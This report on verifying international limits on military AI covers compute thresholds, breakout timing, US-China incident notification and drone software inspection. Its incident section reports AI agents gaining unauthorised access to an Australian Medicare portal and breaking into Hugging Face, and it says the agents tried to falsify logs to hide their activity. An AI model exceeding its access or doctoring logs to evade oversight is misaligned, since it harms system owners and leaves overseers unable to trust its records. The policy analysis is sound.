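# Verifying limits on military AI, and whether a state could time a violation to escape detection

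## What verification of military AI means and why timing matters

Verification of military AI means collecting and judging evidence on whether a state keeps an agreed rule about the artificial intelligence (AI) that its armed forces build or use. The rule may forbid something, such as a weapon that picks and attacks human targets without a person deciding on the strike, or only require the state to report something, such as the training of a very large AI system. Most of the vocabulary comes from nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union began writing verification provisions into their agreements in the late 1950s (Woolf, 2011, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*). Over the next three decades, they went from watching each other by satellite to admitting inspectors to missile sites.

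Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, define arms control as any agreement between states to control the research, development, production, fielding or employment of certain weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, call an AI system military if a state's military institutions develop, operate or use it. That definition covers a program that schedules lorry repairs as well as an armed drone. Nobody could enforce a treaty against all military AI, and Lamberth and Scharre compare the idea to nineteenth-century states agreeing not to industrialise. An agreement therefore has to name particular activities, and those activities determine what evidence inspectors need.

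When the evidence arrives also matters. A state that learns of a violation while its rival is still building the system can protest, impose sanctions or start building one too. Some of those responses come too late once the rival's system works.

### How AI systems are trained and run

Most of the AI systems at issue are models, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that no programmer writes by hand. During training, computers process large amounts of data and adjust these numbers until the model performs well. Running the finished model, for instance to translate an intercepted message or spot a vehicle in a drone's video, is a separate activity called inference. A trained model is a file, so its owner can copy it to other machines, and closing the site that trained it does not remove the copies.

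Training and inference both use compute, which can mean either processing capacity or the amount of calculation performed. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) writes that compute, for a leading AI laboratory, means the chips, data centres and electricity it uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the term "large-scale" only to the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. An operation of that size needs buildings, cooling and a great deal of power, all of which leave traces that an outsider can look for.

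It is harder to see what the chips are used for. A laboratory uses the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research, as Gan notes, and it can move capacity between these jobs. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A company may also train a general-purpose model for paying customers, which a defence contractor may then adapt for planning drone missions. Fujimoto and Benz describe partnerships between contractors and prominent AI companies with this kind of purpose. The early nuclear programmes were different because governments led them from the start.

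Daley places large AI clusters between two older cases, missile silos and fermenters. A silo does not move, and a satellite can identify it. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and nobody can tell which from the outside. A cluster is large like a silo but has many uses like a fermenter, so an inspector who has found one and counted its chips still does not know whether the state is breaking a rule.

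### Use, fielding and development

An agreement could regulate how armed forces use AI. The usual proposal is to require human control over force, meaning that a person must decide to attack or at least be able to call the attack off. Evidence of compliance would come from what operators and machines do during exercises and in war. States can base a rule on purpose, as they did in the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to blind but sets no limit on a laser's power. However, Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. Most rules on human control would be of the second kind.

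A limit could instead cover the weapons and command software that armed forces have in service. Command software gathers reports from sensors, sorts them and proposes actions to officers. Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's strategy for connecting its forces' networks, has three parts called "sense", "make sense" and "act", and Fujimoto and Benz consider AI central to "make sense". An inspector would have to examine the code inside equipment as well as the equipment itself, because a weapon with a forbidden algorithm may look exactly like the same weapon without one.

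Or the agreement could cover development, before a model has any military assignment. Daley considers a case in which the United States and China must declare in advance every training run on covered chips that exceeds a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold, and may carry out such runs only under monitoring. A declared site is a facility that a state has reported and opened to agreed monitoring, while an undeclared site is one that falls under the agreement but that the state has kept secret. Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's task into confirming that declared computing was what the state claimed and making sure that no undeclared computing took place, in either known or hidden data centres.

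Development looks like the easiest of these to check. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include building special monitoring hardware and a jointly checked data centre for sensitive calculations. They expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI inside weapons and other mobile devices. But development is also the furthest of these activities from the battlefield, and inspectors can learn little from a count of calculations about what a model will do in a war. Baker and colleagues warn that even if a state can verify a technical rule perfectly, it must still analyse separately whether the rule addresses the danger that worried it.

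### Confidence-building and verification

States can reduce the danger of misreading one another without agreeing to arms limits. A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise. Fujimoto and Benz define these measures by their aim of lowering risk through transparency and cooperation, whereas arms control relies on agreed limits and reductions. They suspect it may be too early for limits on military AI and point to confidence-building as the tool diplomats can use in the meantime.

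Confidence-building and verification overlap in practice. In 1986 the states meeting in Stockholm agreed on confidence-building measures for Europe that included data on military exercises, invitations to observers and on-site inspection. Announcing an exercise builds some confidence, and letting another government send someone to check the announcement adds verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also links the two, describing verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations.

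Woolf breaks a verification regime into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. Applied to a compute threshold, the sequence would run roughly like this:

1. The text of the agreement fixes the threshold and says which chips and sites count.
2. Monitoring gathers data, partly through national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence) and partly through inspections to which the other side has consented.
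3. Analysts compare the sources and discover, say, that a declared site has drawn more power than its reported work would need.
4. Political leaders evaluate the finding. They decide whether it amounts to a violation and whether the violation matters.
5. The state seeks a resolution: it asks for an explanation, demands a correction, changes its own forces to offset the gain or leaves the agreement.

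The fourth step requires judgement, however good the instruments are. Early in 1963, Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but Daley explains that both numbers were based on political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

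Verification always leaves some doubt. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, says in its safeguards glossary that it does not provide absolute assurance, and it hopes the risk of early detection will deter cheating. In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. The Reagan administration found this too lenient and asked for "effective verification", which also had to catch smaller violations that called only for a political reply. Woolf observes that the two standards were much the same as presented in Senate testimony, with both requiring detection in time to respond.

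### The test of timely detection

Breakout is the move from compliance, or apparent compliance, to a prohibited capability, and breakout time runs from the first prohibited step until the capability is usable. Detection is timely if

**detection delay + assessment time + response time < breakout time.**

Detection delay is the time from the first prohibited step to the first solid evidence of it. Assessment time covers the analysis and political evaluation of that evidence. Response time is the time other states then need to stop the violation or cancel its benefit.

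Suppose a state needs six months to train a forbidden model and put it to military use. Inspectors find evidence after three months, governments take another month to agree on what it means, and their response takes a month to have an effect. The response therefore takes effect after five months, one month before the model is ready. If the violator needs only four months and the other times stay the same, governments finish their assessment on the day the model is ready, and their response takes effect a month too late. To leave enough time for assessment and response, inspectors would have to find the violation in less than two months.

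The older, nuclear version of this test shows why assessment and response should be counted separately from detection. The stated objective of IAEA safeguards is the "timely detection" of a diversion of nuclear material. To quantify "timely", the agency estimated how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal weapon components, and set a target for how soon inspectors should notice that some was missing. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, compared the two sets of figures.

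| Material | Estimated time to make weapon components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In the top two rows, the inspectors could meet their goal and still arrive after the components were finished. Cochran also objected that quicker detection would not have been enough. Even if the alarm came within ten days, the agency's staff would still have to write a report, its board would have to refer the matter to the UN Security Council, and diplomats would have to apply pressure, all before the state had finished its work. A test that only requires detection before breakout can be met by an alarm that leaves no time to respond.

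The agency's estimates in the table are for the worst case, in which the state already has every facility it needs, has tested its processes and has built the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. Cochran calculates that Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, which provides a historical check on the estimate for the metal-working stage.

Estimates for AI have no such record behind them. Gan works through a scenario in which two leading countries agree to pause development of their most capable models. One country is six months ahead when both stop. If the other secretly resumes work, the leader is safe only if it detects the cheating and restarts its own programme, or the pause ends, before the other country catches up. Catching up takes 12 months if the secret work begins at the start of the pause. Because both countries keep installing chips, it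 takes only 8.61 months if the work begins a year later, and 5.74 months if it begins after two years. A monitoring system that needs ten months to notice a secret programme would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. These numbers rest on assumed rates of growth and diffusion, but growth in compute alone is enough to make the catch-up time shrink.

Breakout times could also shorten abruptly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, raises the possibility that AI systems able to automate AI research would make breakout times very short even for a state with limited compute. Analysts also disagree about when breakout is complete, since a usable model may fall well short of a decisive capability, one that would let its holder overcome a rival's means of defence or retaliation.

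The response term is as open to doubt as the others. One month is plausible if the other states can turn idle or civilian chips over to a programme of their own, but not if they must first build a data centre. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put the fastest completed construction of a frontier data centre at about four months and the fastest planned construction at gigawatt scale at 12 months. With a four-month response, the left-hand side in the six-month example grows to eight months. Sanctions or sabotage would have other delays. A response aimed at the training site also achieves little once the finished model has been copied elsewhere. Daley says a regime provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a run only at that stage.

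### Four ways to use timing

A state that intends to cheat can try to choose its moment so that the sum on the left grows or the breakout time on the right shrinks. It has four ways of doing so:

- It can act between inspections, for example by changing a weapon's software after the inspectors leave, a contest of timing that theorists study in models called inspection games.
- It can prepare lawfully, assembling the chips, data and staff that the rule allows, and then cross the line fast.
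- It can finish the prohibited system in secret and hold it for a crisis.
- It can wait until the rule lapses, using the last months before expiry to prepare as Finke expects some developers would, or until better training methods deliver the feared capability below the agreed compute threshold.

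## What states now tell each other about military AI

No treaty in force limits military AI as such, and no agreement gives foreign inspectors access to the software, so a state has no such limit to violate and no inspections to time a violation around. Governments have endorsed voluntary principles and held talks at the United Nations (UN), and the United States and China have promised to warn each other about accidents. Nobody checks what governments disclose under these arrangements.

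| Arrangement | What governments disclose | Who receives it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | Their own accounts of how they apply its principles | The public and other endorsing states | No fixed schedule |
| REAIM summits (2023, 2024, 2026) | National policies, as delegations choose to present them | Other delegations | At each summit |
| UN exchanges under resolution 80/58 | Views on risks and possible rules | All UN members and other participants | One three-day meeting, June 2026 |
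| Autonomous-weapons talks | Negotiating positions and proposals | Parties to the convention | At meetings over the next two years |
| US-China dialogue on AI | Views on risks and benefits | The other government | One exchange due by November 2026 |
| US-China incident channel | Notice of AI incidents | The other government | When an incident occurs |

### Principles without reports

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration is not legally binding. States that endorse it agree to review the legality of their military AI, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses, train operators, test systems throughout their service life, and keep the ability to switch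 off any that behave in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised text omits that passage.

Endorsing states also promise to make their commitment public and release appropriate information about how they carry it out. Each government decides what is appropriate, so a ministry could keep this promise by publishing a policy paper that names no weapon and gives no test results.

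The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in the same month as the declaration. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action there. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 governments endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China declined. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a list of 20 principles, and the United States and China both declined. One of the principles encourages states to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only where national security allows. Support shrank as the texts became more specific, though none required a state to report a particular system.

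### The Geneva exchanges

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, on AI in the military domain and its implications for international security. It set up a three-day meeting in Geneva, open to all member states and to the Red Cross, academics, campaigners and companies. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the meeting was for sharing views on an earlier report by the Secretary-General. UNODA had to give a factual summary to the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The two paragraphs that set up the meeting contain no request for governments to provide data on their own weapons.

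UN members met from 15 to 17 June 2026 to discuss military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that this was the first meeting of its kind under UN auspices and that the United States did not attend. The applications discussed included the Maven Smart System, which US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April.

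Many participants feared that faster decisions would leave officers less time to think and let machine errors kill civilians or escalate a conflict. Delegates considered remedies including a binding ban on AI in targeting, information exchanges, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative rejected anything binding. The participants did not agree on remedies, but they largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador suggested spending the following months working on options for the General Assembly's autumn session.

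### Two more years for autonomous weapons

Separate, older talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of arms through protocols. One of these, the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, has no provision for inspections.

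The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed beforehand that states formally negotiate a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The parties decide by consensus, so one objector can stop a new measure. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a First Committee resolution calling for negotiations, but a majority in that committee cannot override an objection under the convention.

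As a compromise, the parties gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. If the experts recommend a protocol and the parties adopt it, it will enter into force six months after the twentieth state consents and will bind only the states that accept it.

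Nakamitsu was also disappointed that procedural disagreements prevented the conference from reviewing how parties were carrying out the existing convention. That is a poor sign for a future protocol on autonomous weapons, which would need such reviews even more if it had no inspections.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Checking compliance with either ban would require examining software, which is a separate technical problem. For now, the talks do not require any state to tell the other parties when it starts developing an autonomous weapon, finishes one or sends it to a unit.

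### The record between the United States and China

In November 2024 the two governments affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but provided no way to verify compliance. The commitment covers only that decision. Software can still sort the warnings and draft the options that a leader sees before deciding. War on the Rocks (2026), an online magazine on strategy and defence, argues that AI in those supporting roles could distort a threat assessment or push leaders towards escalation.

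The United States and China resumed contacts on AI alongside trade negotiations in September 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. President Xi Jinping then visited the White House, and each government published its own account of what he and President Donald Trump had agreed.

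The American account was more specific than the Chinese one. It announced a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November 2026. The Chinese account said the two countries could continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse. It also said AI had to stay under human control. War on the Rocks classes these arrangements as confidence-building measures because they include no verification or enforcement and leave both countries free to develop whatever they like.

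It is unconfirmed whether the promised exchange took place. Bessent said in New York on 10 November that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention a session of the dialogue or military decisions.

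By contrast, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that China's commerce ministry did announce the first meeting of the new US-China Board of Trade, held by video on 13 November. Officials may have held an AI session without publicity, or the governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the exchange, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two countries met even this modest deadline.

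A day later, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Only the American side reported this agreement. In the same interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first statement would require a person to take part each time a drone's software chose a target, while the second would allow a general to order the operation and leave every later strike to the machine.

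Neither wording explains what a person must do to be "involved". An officer who takes a minute to approve a software-generated list of 500 targets is involved in the decision, but he can hardly have examined the list. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the US government broadcaster VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. He added that China's armed forces want AI precisely because it could let them decide faster than an opponent.

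VOA reported that neither government included the understanding in a written statement after the talks. More than a week after the meeting, neither had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, although in September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or give a timetable.

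An oral understanding may still have some value, since it gives each leader some reason to ask his generals where machines make decisions. But China and the United States have never agreed on the wording of a rule, so neither can accuse the other of breaking it. If their officials remember the conversation differently, they have no text to consult.

### From an incident to a notice

Of these arrangements, only the incident channel would convey facts about particular events. Washington and Beijing have published few details about it, but specialists told VOA what it would need. An exchange would pass through five steps, each of which can take time.

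1. An event of an agreed kind sets the process off. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, suggests one such trigger: an autonomous AI agent (a program that carries out a series of actions on computers without step-by-step instructions) gains unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource in either country. Nothing happens until somebody notices and connects the intrusion to the agent.
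2. Officials decide whether the event is serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, expects a threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Measuring the damage takes time, and an agency that fears embarrassment can spend longer on it than it needs to.
3. A deadline limits how long the notifying state may wait. The drafters have to choose whether the clock starts at the event, at its discovery or once investigators are sure of the cause. A 48-hour limit that starts only with a confirmed cause would allow months of silence before it.
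4. The notice goes to a named recipient. Triolo thinks both sides would need technical staff for this, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says an incident that affects nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.
5. The recipient asks questions, and the sender supplies enough detail to show what happened and whether it has stopped. Logs that would settle the matter may also expose how a system works, and Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect such information.

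When a company operates the system, another stage comes before these. Triolo says each government would need a domestic rule requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. Without one, officials in Washington might learn about an American AI agent's intrusion from the Chinese ministry that suffered it.

An incident in Australia shows how long it can take to discover and report an incident even when no rival government is involved. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Depending on the day in August, the company took 44 to 74 days to find out and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

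A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the second of these periods. The first depended on how well OpenAI monitored its agents. OpenAI was faster in another case that summer, when nearly 700 agents running on its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in, so OpenAI had a reason to look. VOA reports that the agents also tried to falsify logs to hide their activity. An operator that intends to report an incident may therefore find that its records are wrong.

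The Australian report also went directly from a company to the government whose system it had affected. Under Triolo's scheme, a company would report an intrusion in China to Washington, where officials would assess the report and remove sensitive details before sending anything to Beijing. Even 84 days would be too slow for the four-month breakout described earlier, in which inspectors had less than two months to find the violation.

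### Accidents and deliberate silence

Notices are most useful when the sender has nothing to gain from a misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes a test and shuts down a hospital network in Shanghai. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to the United States and must decide whether an American military unit is behind it. They can check their own records against a message that names the agent, gives the time it escaped and confirms that engineers have stopped it. If the details match, Beijing has less reason to retaliate for an accident.

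The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which has studied confidence-building measures for AI since 2022, distinguishes dangers within the technology, such as system failure or tampering by an opponent, from dangers to international security, such as miscalculation and escalation. An incident channel addresses cases where the first kind of danger leads to the second. War on the Rocks describes one from spring 2026. During the American operation against Iran, an AI system produced a false intelligence report that almost led to war between Washington and Beijing. A quick call could help in such a case, but only if officials doubted the report enough to make it.

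This view has historical support. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to reduce the danger of maritime crises. In 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. None of these measures required either side to give up a weapon, which helps explain why two rivals could accept them. Similarly, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September 2026 summit may be close to the most that relations between Washington and Beijing allow.

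However, a notice contains only what the sender chooses to reveal. Sisson divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks with AI, and a government that has ordered an attack can report it as an accident. The recipient can check that account only against its own evidence or records the sender agrees to hand over. A state secretly training a forbidden model has even less reason to report it. It could earn a reputation for candour by promptly reporting minor accidents for years without mentioning the secret site.

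A voluntary measure is also easy to abandon. The Vienna Document, under which European states exchange information about their armed forces, did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022, and in 2023 Russia announced that it would no longer share the information. Such measures may still have some use as a warning, according to War on the Rocks. Once states have built up shared expectations about behaviour, a departure from them may show that something has changed. A missed report in a regular exchange is stronger evidence of change than silence on an incident channel, which is normal when nothing has gone wrong.

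A duty to report would make a state's silence easier to interpret, but only if other evidence revealed what the state had left out. Suppose American satellites find an unreported Chinese data centre, or Chinese intelligence learns of an unreported American one. Today, the discovering government can ask about it, and the other can decline to answer without breaking any promise. If both had agreed to declare such sites, the failure to declare would itself be a violation, which the discovering government could raise before anyone had established what the chips inside were doing. Proposals for stronger notification rules rely on this effect.

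## Inspecting weapons and command systems whose software can change

If an air force declares 200 armed drones, its rivals still do not know whether any of them can attack without a person's decision. An inspector would try to check whether a drone contains AI, which functions the AI can command, and whether a person must approve the use of force. Finding AI is weak evidence of a violation, because almost any rule that states are likely to accept would let a drone use AI to hold a course or manage fuel. The inspector mainly needs to know whether the AI's output can reach the weapon. Command software does not fire weapons itself, so the inspector would check whether it can send a proposed target to a missile crew before an officer approves it.

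A weapon's exterior only partly shows whether it can act without an operator. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) points out that a vehicle with neither a cockpit nor a radio link to an operator is presumably meant to act alone. But a vehicle that has a link may not need it. Full autonomy may be just a setting on a remotely operated weapon, according to *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025). Inspectors also have no settled rule to apply, because the states negotiating on autonomous weapons still disagree about which types to prohibit, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

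### Opening part of the machine

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains why reading all of a weapon's software is unlikely to work as an inspection method. The code is long, even skilled engineers cannot read the parts produced by machine learning, and governments guard it closely. Many experts have assumed that inspectors would need to read everything, because any unread part might contain a program that controls the rest. Mittelsteadt's solution treats a drone as a collection of subsystems, such as navigation, communications, targeting and firing, only some of which matter to any given rule.

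Under his scheme, governments would agree in advance how to divide the drone into verification zones and quarantine zones. A verification zone is a subsystem that the owner opens to inspection. A quarantine zone stays closed, and inspectors assume that it contains AI whether or not it does. The operating system would normally stay closed because it is among the most secret parts.

To check that a drone follows a rule requiring a person to approve every shot, the inspector starts at the subsystem that releases the weapon. She looks for AI in its code and traces every route by which a command can reach it. If all the routes lead back through open subsystems to a human operator, the drone passes. If any route comes from a quarantine zone, she cannot confirm compliance, even if nothing in that zone would send an order to fire.

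Many existing weapons would be hard to inspect this way because their subsystems are interconnected. Designers could physically separate the subsystems with an air gap, meaning no wiring runs between them. They could also route all commands to the weapon through a verification checkpoint, which is software that accepts instructions only from authorised sources. A checkpoint could let a closed navigation system pass on a target's coordinates but block any order from it to fire. The checkpoint's code could be short enough for an inspector to understand.

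A checkpoint may slow the weapon down, and showing its code to foreigners creates a cybersecurity risk. The redesign would also have to wait for new generations of equipment, so a treaty signed now would cover many weapons that inspectors could not yet check.

A quicker method is to look for AI chips, processors built for the parallel arithmetic that AI requires. If the weapon-release subsystem has none and is cut off from the rest of the drone, an inspector can conclude without reading any code that AI probably does not control it. Mittelsteadt based this method partly on a 2019 McKinsey forecast that 70% of the chips in AI systems would be specialised within five years. He concedes that ordinary processors can also run AI, usually more slowly, and may be enough for a small drone, so he recommends the chip check only as a first pass. Kallenborn is more confident, considering a missing AI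 chip strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. That is reasonable for a large aircraft that has to react in real time, but less convincing for the small, cheap drones used in much of the fighting in Ukraine.

Even a perfect record linking a weapon to the person who approved its use doesn't show whether that approval was an effective safeguard. On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that identified the Maven Smart System, which had processed old data listing the school as a military compound, as a likely cause. An inspector checking such software for a human approval step might have found that the step was present and working.

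*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a stricter standard that would require a commander to be able to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. This would rule out much of today's targeting software. To enforce it, inspectors would have to study how officers work as well as how engineers have connected the equipment.

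### Limits on visible features

States could avoid most of these difficulties by following Lamberth and Scharre's suggestion to limit features that outsiders can see and owners cannot easily change, such as size, weight, power, endurance and payload. Governments worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all armed small drones, including those with a human pilot. Several Cold War treaties took this approach. Negotiators were really concerned about nuclear warheads, but they limited whole classes of missiles because a rule on warheads alone would have been harder to verify.

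An inspector could check such a rule with a scale and a tape measure, and the finding would hold until somebody rebuilt the aircraft. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, agrees that a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to verify, because bomb bays, machine guns and hard points (the fittings under a wing or fuselage that hold weapons) are visible. He also thinks it is too late for such a ban, because around 40 countries already own armed drones. A broader rule also requires armed forces to give up more weapons that nobody objected to.

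Rules could instead cover visible behaviour. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of rules for how an uncrewed warship should act near other vessels. Other crews could observe the ship's behaviour, whatever algorithm it used. However, an update could change that behaviour overnight, and no outsider can watch what AI does inside a nuclear command system.

### Why a finding ages

A missile's range depends on its engine, fuel and airframe, so it will stay much the same between inspections unless the owner rebuilds the missile. A drone's autonomy, however, may depend on a few lines of code. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a state could update its software after the inspectors leave, far faster than it could build another missile or a nuclear enrichment plant. If the new software is ready, breakout time for that drone is just the time needed to install it. If that takes an hour, scheduled inspections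 are too infrequent to detect the violation in that time, let alone allow a response.

But a state has to develop new software before it can install it. Gubrud and Altmann argued that militarily potent autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing in autonomous operation, on a scale that would be difficult to hide. If they are right, other states may detect the testing well before any update. Kallenborn points out that a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball sentry guns. Early warning is therefore plausible for a coordinated swarm designed to sink warships, but much less plausible for a cheap drone that attacks any vehicle its camera detects.

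Mittelsteadt proposes several ways to keep an inspection's findings valid for longer. The most developed uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a mathematical function computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the 39,808 words of Genesis in the King James Bible into 64 characters. An inspector can therefore take away a hash of the approved code without taking the code. If the hash is different on the next visit, somebody has changed the software. A device on a drone could also compute the hash at intervals and transmit it, although Mittelsteadt describes this device as theoretical.

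An inspector cannot tell from a new fingerprint what has changed in the software. An update that corrects a map produces a mismatch, as does one that changes how targets are selected, so the inspector has to trace the commands again in either case. An air force that updates its drones every month would therefore need monthly inspections.

Mittelsteadt also considers obfuscation, which scrambles code so that it still runs but people cannot read it. Inspectors could keep a scrambled copy for comparison. Obfuscation was a weak option when he wrote, because DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, estimated that the best techniques took only about a day to crack.

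His last method uses Van Eck radiation, the faint electromagnetic emissions that electronic devices give off as they process code. With the owner's consent, inspectors would fit a sensor to the drone, record the patterns that its approved software produces, and have the sensor report any unfamiliar pattern. A complex machine's emissions are too mixed together to show which algorithms it is running, so the owner can accept monitoring without revealing the code.

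Researchers funded by DARPA tested a nearly identical method for finding malware and detected it more than 99% of the time. The method may not work as well for detecting a change in who controls a weapon, and the detection rate doesn't count false alarms. If a sensor wrongly reported one flight in a hundred, 200 drones flying once a day would produce two false alarms daily. The emissions also change as chips wear out, and nearby power lines or radar jammers can disturb them. Software that learns as it operates could also change its emissions.

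False alarms would be most dangerous just before a war. Lamberth and Scharre describe a military that makes an ordinary software improvement shortly before a conflict and sets off an alert, which other states take as proof of a violation. They suggest building the regulated function into hardware, such as read-only memory, so that changing it requires replacing a part. That would make a drone more like a missile, but it would also make faults in that function slower to fix.

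Special hardware could also give continuing assurances about how a military drone makes decisions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* considers this idea but calls it quite speculative. The owner could stop the verification at any moment, so the arrangement would last only while both sides wanted it and each could retaliate if the other withdrew.

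### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann regard it as virtually impossible to prove that software contains no autonomous option. They would ask a state to prove something narrower, that a person controlled each attack that took place. Their system would work as follows:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
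2. When the operator orders an attack, a device called a glass box computes a hash of this record and adds the time. The name reflects the fact that its hardware and software are public, unlike those of a black box.
3. The console's device sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the drone, which separately logs when the weapon fires.
4. The state keeps the full record. Inspectors from an international body collect the hashes on periodic visits and learn nothing about the operation from them.
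5. If the body later has reason to suspect an attack, it asks for the record, computes the hash again and compares the two.

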